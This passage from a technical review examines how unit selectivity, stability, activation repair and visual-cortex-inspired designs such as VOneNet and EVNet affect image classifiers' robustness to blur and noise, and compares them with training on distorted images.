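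The conflict with the ResNet-18 experiment is harder to explain by a difference in definitions, because semantic consistency is also based on classes. Each unit trained with the non-negative method responds almost exclusively to one class, so its class selectivity is probably high, yet these units still did better under noise.

The results may differ because the methods act on different layers. Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity in every layer except the output layer, while the monosemantic methods act on the features fed directly into a linear classifier. The rotation argument shows that the selectivity of single units makes no difference in itself to such a classifier. Selectivity could well be harmful in the middle of a network but harmless just before the classifier.

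The studies also differ in training. Leavitt and Morcos raised selectivity by rewarding it, which sharply lowered clean accuracy, so their highly selective networks were poor classifiers even without noise. By contrast, the monosemantic features lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on ImageNet-100. Leavitt and Morcos's clearest result is that penalizing selectivity helps, but none of the other studies tested this by lowering selectivity below its normal level.

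The kind of noise explains little, since the penalty improved ResNet-18 under all three noises in Tiny ImageNet-C. Blur could be more revealing, because sparse layers with a fixed threshold might help with noise and hurt with blur. Suppose a layer ignores responses below 0.3, a real feature produces 0.5 and noise produces 0.1. The threshold removes the noise and keeps the feature. But if blur halves the feature's response to 0.25, the threshold removes the feature too. Blur should hurt a k-winners layer less, because that layer only compares units with one another. Teti and colleagues' results for individual distortions in CIFAR-10-C are relevant because they include blurs, but nobody seems to have tested the prediction directly.

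An experiment that varied selectivity and sparsity separately would settle most of this question. One could train four groups of ResNet-18s on ImageNet-100, with and without a selectivity penalty and with either ReLU or k-winners layers. Each group would need several random starts, similar clean accuracy and separate scores for blur and noise. If the penalty helped with both kinds of layer, and k-winners helped with and without the penalty, both sets of findings would hold, one for selectivity and the other for sparsity. If the penalty stopped helping once activity was sparse, its benefit would probably come from how many units are active. Repeating the experiment with the penalty only in the early blocks, and then only in the last, would show whether its effect depends on the layer.

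## Which neurons carry the damage, and does repairing them help?

A penalty on selectivity changes all of a network's units at once. A more direct approach is to trace a distortion through the network unit by unit, find the units it affects, and repair them. But a unit can be related to a distortion in several ways, and studies measure different ones.

| Property of a unit | How to measure it |
|---|---|
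| Selectivity for a class | Compare its average responses to clean images of different classes |
| Selectivity for a distortion | Compare its response to that distortion with its responses to other patterns |
| Sensitivity to a distortion | Compare its responses to the same picture with and without the distortion |
| Causal importance | Change its response and measure how the network's output changes |

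Suppose noise changes unit A's response by 10 and unit B's by 1, and a later layer multiplies A by 0.01 and B by 2 to calculate the score for "cat". A is ten times as sensitive to noise, but the change in A shifts the score by only 0.1, while the change in B shifts it by 2, so B is the unit to repair. This is true whether or not either unit is selective for cats or any other class.

### Stable and unstable units

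Yang and colleagues measured sensitivity. Their stability score divides the change in a unit's output by the change in the input:

D = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖

Here x is the clean image, h(x) is the distorted one, and z and ẑ are the unit's maps for x and h(x) respectively. The double bars give the size of a change as the square root of the sum of its squares, with some normalisation. A low score means the unit is stable.

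In a trained ResNet-18, the share of responses with a score below any given threshold fell from the first layer to the deepest ones under noise, blur and fog. This agrees with the older idea that small errors grow as they pass through a network. But the score compares each layer's responses with the pixels, so a deep layer would also score worse if its responses were simply larger.

Yang and colleagues tested whether stable units matter by ranking the units in the first layer by stability, keeping either the more stable or the less stable half, and setting the others to zero. They then trained a new linear classifier on clean images and measured how far its accuracy fell on distorted ones. Accuracy fell less with the more stable half for all 15 distortions in ImageNet-C.

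This is causal evidence, because the two networks differ only in which half of the first layer is active. However, the result is measured as a drop in accuracy, which can be small just because clean accuracy was low. The stable half of the layer could therefore produce this result by carrying less information.

### Can a unit be stable because it carries little information?

Simple filters show how this can happen. The table gives their stability scores, without the normalisation, for the row of eight pixels from the first section, using the versions with read-out noise and Gaussian blur. The scores use responses after the ReLU, which hides part of the noise by setting the edge filters' negative responses to zero.

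| Filter | Score under noise | Score under blur |
|---|---|---|
| Edge filter (−1, 1) | 1.14 | 1.73 |
| Weak edge filter (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Averaging filter (½, ½) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Filter with all weights zero | 0 | 0 |

The filter with zero weights is perfectly stable but useless. The weak edge filter looks ten times as stable as the ordinary one, but it carries the same information, and a later layer could undo the difference by multiplying its output by ten. Batch normalization rescales each unit's responses, which reduces this problem if the score is computed after normalization.

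The averaging filter is less disturbed by noise, but it carries information only about broad shapes. Choosing stable units may therefore mean choosing units that ignore fine detail.

Dividing a unit's change by its usual spread on clean images would remove the effect of scale. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues did this for one of their concept models, in which the length of each concept's weight vector was arbitrary. They also found that in DCBM, which takes its concepts from image crops, the least stable concepts tended to come from small, blurry crops. Shrinking the crops behind some stable concepts to 16 pixels on the short side raised the typical shift under distortion from 0.044 to 0.106.

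Their unstable concepts were useful too. Fixing these concepts at their average values without retraining the classifier made accuracy collapse. Removing them helped only after the classifier was retrained to work without them.

### Training with stable filters

Yang and colleagues built a training method on their findings, called Suppress and Diversify. It works on the first layer during the first five epochs:

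1. After each epoch, a program makes altered copies of some training images by changing the contrast and adding noise.
2. It measures how similar the layer's responses to the clean and altered images are, and stores the layer's filters if they score better than the stored ones.
3. At the end, it keeps the more stable half of the stored filters. It replaces the rest with rearranged copies of that half, made by shuffling the input channels and then flipping or transposing the weights.
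4. It freezes the new layer and trains the rest of the network as usual.

The score in step 2 has a second term meant to measure how well the filters tell classes apart, but this term depends only on how many epochs have passed. It favours filters from later epochs regardless of what they can distinguish, so it does little to exclude filters that are stable but uninformative.

This method lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.4, but also lowered its clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%. Accuracy on distorted images rose from 39.2% to 42.7%, so the model improved in absolute terms, not just relative to its clean accuracy. On ImageNet-C-bar, whose distortions are less familiar, the score improved only from 79.4 to 78.2. The gain may be smaller there because the method selects filters using noise and contrast changes, which also appear in ImageNet-C.

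The gains differ a lot between distortions. The table gives corruption errors for a ResNet-50 trained with a longer, more modern recipe. The recipe lowers the overall mCE to 66.5, and adding the method lowers it further to 61.5.

| Distortion | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, average of three types | 68.2 | 57.2 |
| Blur, average of four types | 74.8 | 71.0 |
| Pixelation | 80.7 | 54.7 |
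| Fog | 48.8 | 52.5 |
| Brightness | 46.4 | 50.2 |

Performance improved far more on noisy images than on blurred ones, and it got worse on foggy ones. Yin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in networks they trained on noise or gave a low-pass filter. This supports the suspicion that stable filters are mostly those that respond to coarser patterns.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from stability. In ResNet-18, selecting stable filters without adding rearranged copies raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 33.5%, and adding the copies raised it to 34.8%. Across eight random starts, the full method scored between 34.2% and 37.6%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the full gain is real, but the 0.6 points from selection alone could be chance. Adding random noise to the stable filters' weights worked about as well as flipping them. The obvious control is to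 run the same procedure with the least stable half of the filters, or with a random half.

Two other tests suggest a trade-off between stability and information. Keeping only the most stable 5% of filters and filling the layer with copies of them lowered accuracy on clean images from 69.2% to 59.0%, although any 5% might have been too few. Measuring similarity by the plain size of the change, which favours weak responses, gave better accuracy on distorted images (36.8%) but worse accuracy on clean ones (67.4%) than the standard measure.

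The method stopped helping in deeper layers. At the deepest position tested, accuracy on distorted images fell to 30.6%, below that of the ordinary network, even though stable units are scarcest there. After five epochs, filters in deep layers have probably not learned enough to be worth freezing.

### Giving units back their clean responses

Activation patching measures causal importance more directly. A researcher runs the network on a clean picture and on a distorted copy, replaces one unit's response in the distorted run with its response from the clean run, and measures how much the output improves. The ablation studies described earlier set units to zero, which tests how much the network depends on a unit rather than how much the unit's distorted response harms the output.

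Borkar and Karam (2017), in *DeepCorrect*, did this for every convolutional filter in AlexNet under Gaussian blur and noise. They defined a filter's correction priority as

τ = accuracy with the filter's clean output − accuracy without it

where both accuracies are for distorted images. In the first layer, the filters with the highest priority under blur were mostly edge detectors that ignore colour. Under noise, they were a mixture of edge detectors and filters for patches of colour. This makes sense, because blur softens edges but mostly preserves the colour of larger areas, while noise disturbs both.

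Correcting the top half of the filters in any one layer recovered much of the lost accuracy. Correcting a random half might also have recovered much of it, so this result alone doesn't prove that the damage is concentrated in a few filters.

The clean picture isn't available in practice, so Borkar and Karam trained small stacks of extra layers to correct the high-priority filters and left the original weights unchanged. They trained the extra layers on clean and distorted pictures, with the same kinds of blur and noise as in the test. The table gives average accuracy over the strengths of blur and noise tested.

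| Method | Gaussian blur | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AlexNet | 23.1% | 23.8% |
| Retraining the whole network on distorted images | 46.0% | 48.9% |
| Correcting high-priority filters | 50.7% | 50.9% |
| Cleaning the picture first, then ordinary AlexNet | 21.9% | 50.3% |

The best evidence for the ranking is a control in which correcting the top 50% of filters worked better than correcting the bottom 75%, so the benefit does not come only from the extra layers. Correction also raised ResNet-18's accuracy under defocus blur from 35.8% to 60.1%, compared with 56.2% after ordinary retraining.

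The last row of the table weakens the case for repairing units to deal with noise. A standard denoising program called BM3D did almost as well without changing the network, although it had to be given the strength of the noise. For blur, the deblurring program made results slightly worse, so correction inside the network had a real advantage.

### Speckle in a radar-image model

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, asked whether the units that respond to a distortion are also the ones to repair. They studied speckle, the grainy noise in radar images, which arises when echoes from many small reflectors interfere. Speckle multiplies the true brightness R by a random factor S:

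I = R · S

S has a mean of 1 and, in the study's main experiments, a standard deviation of 1, so the noise is as large as the signal at every brightness. A camera's shot noise, by contrast, becomes weaker relative to the signal in bright areas. But the model receives the logarithm of the brightness, and log I = log R + log S, so speckle becomes additive noise with a skewed distribution.

The model, SARMAE, is a vision transformer that sees 49 of an image's 196 patches and reconstructs the rest. Each of its 12 blocks first exchanges information between patches and then processes each patch separately in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 3,072 neurons. Singh and Krishna generated artificial scenes of edges, stripes and blocks, so they knew the true picture, and scored each reconstruction by its correlation with that picture. Recovery is the share of the lost correlation that a repair restores:

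recovery = (repaired − noisy) / (clean − noisy)

In one set of 72 scenes, the correlation was 0.951 for clean inputs. Speckle lowered it to 0.678, and a repair raised it to 0.801, recovering 45% of the loss (0.123 of 0.273).

In SARMAE, 38 neurons responded more strongly to speckle than to similar patterns, and 36 of these stayed selective when most of the image was hidden. Replacing the responses of those 36 with their responses to the clean image made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5% (95% interval −4.9% to −0.1%). SARMAE's training included simulated speckle, so the model may have learned to use these neurons to estimate how noisy an image is. If so, restoring their clean responses while everything else remained noisy would make the model underestimate the noise.

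The researchers next looked for neurons whose repair would help. For each neuron in the first MLP, they multiplied the difference between its clean and noisy responses by the effect that a small change in its response has on the correlation:

attribution = Σ (clean response − noisy response) × (change in correlation per unit of response)

The sum is over positions in the image, and the multiplication is the same as in the example of units A and B. Restoring the 64 neurons with the highest attribution, about 2% of the layer, recovered 44.1% of the lost correlation on new scenes. Restoring the whole layer recovered about 80%, and Singh and Krishna chose the smallest set that recovered more than half of that, so the 44.1% partly reflects how they chose the set.

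A second group of new scenes compared ways of choosing and repairing 64 neurons in the first MLP.

| Repair | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Highest attribution | 44.7% |
| Largest change under speckle (sensitivity) | 29.1% |
| Three random sets | 0.2% to 5.1% |
| Highest attribution, with clean responses from a different scene | −20.2% |

The last row used changes of the same size as a correct repair that recovered 44.4%. The benefit therefore depends on restoring information about the right scene, not just on making a large change. Sensitivity was a fairly good guide to importance, unlike selectivity for speckle. In a fairer comparison, using equal numbers of neurons in the deeper layers, repairing neurons chosen by attribution recovered 18.8%, while repairing those chosen by selectivity recovered −3.1%.

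Singh and Krishna also restored the 64 neurons while holding the 36 speckle-selective ones at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the gain remained. The selective neurons therefore hardly need to change for the repair to work, but this doesn't show that the model could do without them, because they were still contributing their noisy responses. Holding some of the signals in three parts of the decoder, the half of the model that draws the picture, removed 37.4% of the gain.

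The 64 neurons matter for clean images too. Holding them at their average values lowered the correlation by 0.042, while doing the same to comparable sets of other neurons had almost no effect. These neurons evidently carry information about the scene, and speckle does harm by disturbing them.

These results fit those of Morcos and colleagues, who found that a unit's class selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. But the results can't be used to test the claim that low class selectivity makes networks robust, because reconstruction involves no classes. Measuring class selectivity and correction priority for the same units in an image classifier would show whether the two are related, but nobody appears to have done this.

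### Other models and other repairs

The best place for a repair varies between models. In a similar transformer trained on ImageNet photographs, restoring the third MLP, rather than the first, worked best. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) patched the image encoders of models that answer questions about pictures, using 15 distortions at the highest severity. In one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, restoring the first MLP recovered most of the loss caused by blur. That experiment replaced a whole MLP at a time, so it doesn't show whether restoring a few neurons would have been enough.

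The same paper treats the recovery from clean responses as an upper limit for any correction in the same place, but Singh and Krishna's results suggest that a correction can exceed it. They reversed only the part of each neuron's change that a linear approximation predicts. Doing this across the whole first MLP recovered 92.6%, compared with 82.1% for the exact clean responses. A neuron's clean response may not be the best one when the rest of the network is still noisy.

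Repair is also harder without the clean image. Singh and Krishna trained a simple linear model to predict the 64 neurons' clean responses from noisy ones, which recovered 20.6%. Filtering the image beforehand with a box filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of the 7 by 7 square around it, recovered 47.6% and did less harm to clean inputs. The artificial scenes have large uniform areas, which suit averaging, but the filter also outperformed the linear model on real radar images with added speckle.

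The repair barely helped classification. Singh and Krishna trained a linear classifier on SARMAE's features to recognise 19 kinds of land cover. Added speckle lowered the classifier's average precision, a score that is higher when the right images are ranked first, from 47.8 to 28.2 out of 100. Restoring the whole first MLP raised it by 4.3 points, but restoring the 64 neurons changed it by −0.2 (95% interval −1.4 to 0.9). Restoring another set of 64 neurons, chosen for classification, did no better.

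Replacing the first MLP's responses to the original image with its responses to the speckled image reproduced the entire loss in score, but the reverse replacement recovered only about a fifth of it. Each block adds its MLP's output to a copy of the block's input, so noise can also bypass the MLP, and that noise remains when only the MLP's responses are repaired. The box filter cleans both routes. It raised the score on speckled images to 37.1 but lowered the score on the original images to 35.2.

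## Do neurons modelled on the visual cortex make networks more robust?

People and monkeys recognise blurred and noisy objects fairly well, so researchers have tried giving artificial units the properties of real visual neurons. Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond best to edges or stripes with a particular orientation and spatial frequency. Their responses vary randomly when the same picture is shown again, and activity in nearby neurons suppresses these responses. Unlike class selectivity, these properties don't depend on which object is in the picture.

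In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1. The better a network's units predicted the recordings, the more accurate it was under weak adversarial attacks (a correlation of 0.85). They then built VOneNet, a network that contains a model of V1.

### How VOneNet works

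VOneNet replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1. An image passes through it as follows.

1. The network applies 512 Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges, with weights

   w(x, y) = exp(−x²/2σ₁² − y²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πfx + φ)

Here x runs across the stripes and y along them, f is the spatial frequency, φ shifts the stripes sideways, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the patch's size. A program draws the orientations, frequencies and sizes at random from distributions measured in primates. Training never changes these filters.
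2. Half of the filters act as simple cells and pass their output through a ReLU. The other half act as complex cells, each of which uses two filters, g₀ and g₉₀, with stripes a quarter of a cycle apart. A complex cell's response depends on g₀² + g₉₀², which hardly changes when a striped pattern moves sideways.
3. The network rescales the responses to match the firing rates of real neurons and adds Gaussian noise to each one, with a variance equal to the response.
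4. A trained layer compresses the 512 maps, and the rest of the network processes them as usual.

The average response is 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, so the noise in step 3 has a standard deviation of √0.324, or 0.57, which is larger than the average response. This noise is present during both training and testing.

### Small gains under distortion

A VOneNet based on ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 40.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 38.8% for the ordinary ResNet-50, but its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 71.7% compared with 75.6%. Accuracy improved much more under weak adversarial attacks, from 16.4% to 51.1%.

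In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) extended the design. Their EVNet adds a stage before the V1 model that models the retina and the relay station between eye and cortex. They also retrained VOneNet with a few changes. The table gives average accuracies over three random starts.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
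|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| Noise | 29.2% | 35.9% | 39.6% |
| Blur | 34.6% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| Weather | 36.1% | 32.6% | 30.6% |
| Digital | 49.5% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| All 15 distortions | 38.8% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

(The averages in the last row work out only if brightness counts as a digital distortion, which leaves snow, frost and fog as weather.)

VOneNet was much more robust to noise, hardly more robust to blur, and less robust to weather effects. EVNet had a larger gain on noise and a larger loss on weather, but it also improved modestly on blur. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained and low-pass networks had a similar trade-off, so the V1 model may work in much the same way.

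The effect on blur also depends on the rest of the network. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) tested an earlier version of EVNet, without random responses, on Tiny ImageNet-C. Accuracy on distorted images rose by 18% of its original value with ResNet-18 and by 21% with VGG-16. But of all the distortion groups, the ResNet-18 version did worst on blur, while the VGG-16 version did best on it.

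### Taking the V1 model apart

Dapello and colleagues removed or changed one component of VOneNet at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the full VOneNet.

| Change | Distorted | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter properties drawn uniformly instead of from V1 data | −1.1 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| No high-frequency filters | +1.9 | −4.7 | −3.8 |
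| No low-frequency filters | −0.7 | +0.1 | −1.6 |
| No complex cells | +0.6 | +0.8 | −4.5 |
| No simple cells | −4.8 | −2.1 | −2.0 |
| No random variability | +1.5 | +2.6 | −30.6 |

Dapello and colleagues conclude that all the components work together to improve robustness. This is roughly true of their combined score, which averages attacks and distortions, but wrong for distortions alone. Three of the six changes raised accuracy on distorted images but lowered it under attack. Leavitt and Morcos found the same kind of trade-off when they lowered class selectivity.

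The harm from complex cells may come from squaring the filter outputs. If noise in the picture adds variance s² to the output of each filter in the pair, g₀² + g₉₀² rises by 2s² on average, whatever the sign of the noise, so the cell responds to a patch of noise as it would to a patch of stripes.

*Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions* (Baidya, Dapello and colleagues, 2021) gives accuracies for each distortion, so the results for blur can be separated from those for noise. The experiments used ResNet-18 and Tiny ImageNet-C. The noise and blur columns below are averages over the three noises and four blurs.

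| First block | Clean | Noise | Blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.9% | 21.6% | 17.9% | 22.8% | 10.5% |
| Full V1 model | 52.3% | 29.3% | 19.5% | 17.7% | 6.2% |
| V1 model without random variability | 56.0% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Only low-frequency filters | 39.0% | 31.3% | 33.5% | 13.9% | 4.7% |
| Only middle frequencies | 49.3% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 19.5% | 7.1% |
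| Only high frequencies | 54.6% | 26.2% | 16.6% | 18.1% | 6.7% |

Random variability accounts for about two thirds of the V1 model's gain under noise, and for most of its losses in fog and low contrast. Performance on blurred images depends instead on the choice of filter frequencies. A network with only low-frequency filters picks up little of the detail that blur removes. It classifies 33.5% of blurred images correctly, nearly twice as many as the ordinary network, even though it is 20 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

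Adding noise to the training pictures did about as well as the V1 model. Baidya and colleagues report that the noise raised accuracy on distorted pictures by 11% of its original value and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 6%. By my calculation from their table, the full V1 model raised accuracy on distorted pictures by 9% and lowered it on clean ones by 11%.

 The comparison flatters noise training somewhat, because Gaussian noise was also one of the test distortions.

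Baidya and colleagues then averaged the outputs of all eight versions of their V1 network. This combination, which requires running eight networks, scored 34.6% on noise, 27.0% on blur and 59.3% on clean images. Eight copies of the full V1 model, differing only in their random starts, scored 33.5%, 22.2% and 56.8%. Variety among the units therefore helped mainly with blur, which fits the idea that a network is more robust when it uses information from several spatial frequencies.

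### Suppression by neighbouring units

Competition in sparse coding is one form of suppression. Another is divisive normalization, which divides a unit's response by the activity around it. In EVNet, a response x becomes

x / (c + √(x² ∗ w))ⁿ

where x² ∗ w is a weighted average of the squared responses nearby, c is a constant and n sets the strength of the effect.

If c = 1 and n = 1, and the responses around an edge are all about 10, normalization turns each into 10/11, or 0.91. If haze or blur halves them to 5, they become 5/6, or 0.83, so most of the loss disappears. But normalization also turns noise responses of about 1 in an empty patch of sky into 1/2. The edge was ten times as strong as the noise and is now less than twice as strong. A larger c would reduce this problem but protect less against low contrast.

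The measured benefits are small. In *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, a form of divisive normalization raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C from 27.8% to 28.3%, with gains of about one point on defocus blur, brightness, elastic stretching and pixelation. No other V1 component tested improved the overall score. Removing contrast normalization from EVNet changed its accuracy on distorted images by only 0.2 points, well within the variation between random starts. However, Piper and colleagues cite earlier work by Cirincione and colleagues in which normalization made VOneNets more robust to distortions.

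In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026) studied division inside single units. Their units have branches, like real neurons. An outermost branch that receives excitation E and inhibition I computes either E − I or E/(1 + E + I). Units with several levels of dividing branches kept more accuracy under pixel noise, while subtracting units coped better when the whole image became much brighter or dimmer. The constant 1 may explain the second result, since it matters more as the inputs shrink. Letting the network learn this constant partly restored accuracy on dim images.

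Push-pull inhibition is a different mechanism, in which a unit receives excitation from one filter and inhibition from another with the opposite pattern of light and dark:

response = max(0, a) − max(0, b)

where a and b are the outputs of the two filters. If the filters are exact opposites, b = −a and the response is simply a, so the inhibition never reduces a positive response. Piper and colleagues use this fact to leave the step out of EVNet's calculations. To suppress noise, the two filters must differ in some other way, such as width.

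For example, let a be the third pixel minus the second in a row of four, and let b be the average of the first two pixels minus the average of the last two. A real edge, 100 100 200 200, gives a = 100 and b = −100, so the response stays at 100. A noisy row, 180 100 150 90, gives a = 50 and b = 20, so the response to the false edge falls from 50 to 30.

Strisciuglio, Lopez-Antequera and Petkov (2019) introduced such a layer in *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They put it at the start of networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR images, and report considerably better accuracy under noise absent from training, with no real loss of accuracy on clean images. *PushPull-Net* (2024) extended the idea to ResNets and found that it helped most with high-frequency distortions. A ResNet-50 with push-pull units reached an mCE of 49.95 on ImageNet-C, but its training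 also used PRIME, which randomly alters the training images. In Piper and colleagues' tests, PRIME alone raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on distorted images by about 14 points, so the push-pull units account for only part of the result.

### Units that become more brain-like through training

Units can also acquire such properties from their training pictures. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, note that much of what people see is blurred, because the eye has high resolution only at the centre of gaze. They trained eight convolutional network designs on greyscale ImageNet pictures in three ways: with sharp pictures only, with weak blur, or with strong blur. For weak blur, they left 69% of the pictures sharp, based on their estimate of how often objects are out of focus in everyday life. For strong blur, they used Gaussian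 blurs with σ of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often.

They then showed the networks striped patterns to find each unit's preferred spatial frequency. Units in the ordinary networks preferred the highest frequencies, while those in networks trained on strong blur preferred the lowest. In most networks, blur training also made units respond to a wider range of frequencies, particularly in the middle layers.

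| Distortions | Effect of training on strong blur |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur | Better |
| Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise | Better |
| Elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Better |
| Snow, frost, fog, brightness | No clear gain |
| Contrast, saturation, spatter | No clear gain |

The networks improved on noisy images even though their training included no noise. A filter tuned to low frequencies covers more pixels, which averages out some of the noise. Training on strong blur also raised accuracy under a weak adversarial attack from 13.6% to 19.6%.

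Blur-trained networks also matched human brain scans more closely than ordinary networks did, and they better predicted the responses of single neurons in the early visual areas V1 and V2 of monkeys. The monkey recordings showed no difference in the higher areas V4 and IT. Some of the improvement came because blur-trained networks, like the brain, were worse at distinguishing objects in pictures with only fine detail. When people viewed these pictures, their early visual areas responded much the same way to different objects. Blur-trained networks also confused the pictures more than ordinary networks, which told them apart easily.

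In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) compared how well 20 people and eight networks recognised objects in two kinds of noise. One was white noise. The other had the same mix of frequencies as a natural picture, so it formed cloudy shapes. They measured what fraction of the image had to be signal for half of the answers to be correct.

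| | White noise | Cloudy noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary networks | 0.54 | 0.45 |

People needed less signal than networks in both cases. White noise was easier for people than the other kind of noise, but it was harder for networks. Averaging neighbouring pixels would remove much of the white noise, but ordinary networks evidently don't do this.

After training on both kinds of noise and on clean pictures, VGG-19 needed less signal than any of the 20 people, and white noise was easier for it, as it was for them. Its thresholds for individual pictures also matched people's more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.24 to 0.53, though the correlation between two groups of people was 0.94. Jang and colleagues found that the training changed the whole network, with the largest gains in robustness in the higher layers. A fixed first block like VOneNet's can't reproduce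 that by itself. They also report that the training helped somewhat with other distortions, including real-world noise.

### Is it the cortex or the filtering?

For blur and noise, most of the benefit seems to come from filtering and added noise. The clearest sign is an ablation of EVNet. Its retinal filters are round, with a bright centre and a dark surround or the reverse, so they have no preferred orientation:

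w(r) = exp(−r²/r₁²) − k · exp(−r²/r₂²)

Here r is the distance from the filter's centre, r₁ and r₂ are the sizes of the centre and surround, and k is the relative strength of the surround. When Piper and colleagues removed the V1 model and kept only this earlier stage, accuracy on distorted images rose from 41.9% to 42.7%. The gain in robustness therefore doesn't require a fixed bank of oriented filters, although later layers can still learn to detect orientation.

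One retinal property, adjusting to average brightness, seems to help in its own right. EVNet subtracts the image's average brightness from every pixel and divides the result by that average, so doubling the light doesn't change the resulting values. Removing this step lowered accuracy on distorted images by 1.5 points.

*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* provides the strongest evidence that modelling neurons on the visual cortex helps. It tested VOneNets without random variability, so added noise can't explain the result. Filters with properties drawn from V1 measurements raised accuracy on distorted images by a relative 8% or so, while filters drawn uniformly from the same range left it slightly below that of an ordinary network. The V1 version did better on all 15 distortions. Dapello and colleagues found a similar effect in an ablation on ImageNet,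 where uniform sampling removed 1.1 of the 1.2 points that VOneNet had gained.

The V1 version may be more robust simply because it passes less fine detail. The study argues against this explanation on the grounds that both versions have similar numbers of high-frequency filters and that the V1 version is marginally better on clean images. But the strength of the filters' responses also matters, and the study's measurements show that high-frequency filters respond more weakly in the V1 version. In the uniform version, small filters tuned to very fine detail respond most strongly and have a large influence on the next layer. Monkeys' V1 may well be a good guide to which filters to use, but those filters may still work by reducing the influence of fine detail. A useful control would be a uniform set of filters with their strengths adjusted to pass the same amount of each frequency as the V1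 set.

Resemblance to V1 is also a poor predictor of robustness by itself. VOneNet predicts V1 recordings about equally well with and without its random variability, but the two versions differ by 30 points in accuracy under attack. The brain-inspired networks' advantage on distorted images nearly vanishes with better training. When Piper and colleagues trained all three networks with PRIME, accuracy on distorted images was 52.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 53.4% for VOneNet and 53.2% for EVNet. The two brain-inspired networks were 2 and 4 points less accurate than the ResNet-50 on clean images.

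## What has improved robustness most, and how well do current models cope?

The largest gains in robustness to blur and noise have come from changing the training images. Training ResNet-50 on images randomly altered by PRIME improved its performance on distorted images by about 14 points, compared with 3 for EVNet. More recent networks have trained on collections of web images so large that they already contain plenty of blur and noise.

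### Training on blurred and noisy pictures

The most direct way to improve robustness is to distort some of the training pictures. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) measured how many distorted pictures this takes. They varied the share of distorted pictures from 0 to 100% and trained ten ResNet-18 networks for each share, using 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They then tested the networks on clean pictures and on pictures with the same type and strength of distortion as in training.

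Salt-and-pepper noise that turned a fifth of the pixels black or white cut the accuracy of networks trained only on clean images to about 25%. Adding the same noise to 10 to 20% of the training images raised accuracy to about 91%, close to the 93% that ordinary networks reach on clean images. Training on distorted images also raised accuracy under a Gaussian blur of σ = 2 pixels, which is strong for an image 32 pixels wide, from about 20% to above 80%. Distorting more of the training images added little. This agrees with Mintun and colleagues' finding that a very small share of noisy images can be enough.

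Training with salt-and-pepper noise only slightly reduced accuracy on clean images, which was about 92% with the mildest noise and 91% with the strongest. Blur reduced it more. Clean accuracy fell substantially as the share of training images with a blur of σ = 1 or 2 grew, although the paper's phrase "drop around 20%" could mean a fall by 20 points or to 20%. Keeping enough sharp images in the training set seems to prevent most of this loss. Vasiljevic and colleagues' VGG-16 stayed accurate on sharp images after training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images, but not after training on strong blur alone.

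### Does the training transfer?

These networks only had to handle a distortion they had trained on. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, also tested networks on unfamiliar distortions. They trained networks much like ResNet-50 to sort pictures into 16 everyday classes, such as dogs and chairs, using a different distortion for each network. The networks beat people on the distortions they had trained on but did very badly on others.

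In the most striking failure, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance (6.25% with 16 classes) on uniform noise, though the two look much alike to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, with all amounts between two limits equally likely. Part of the reason for the failure may be that the uniform-noise pictures were also grey and had only 30% of their normal contrast.

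Later experiments found more transfer. Training on Gaussian noise made Laugros and colleagues' network almost fully robust to salt-and-pepper noise, and Jang and Tong's blur-trained networks improved on four kinds of noise. But transfer is unreliable even within one family of distortions. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites Vasiljevic and colleagues' finding that training on some blurs can fail to help with other blurs, or with the same blur at a different strength.

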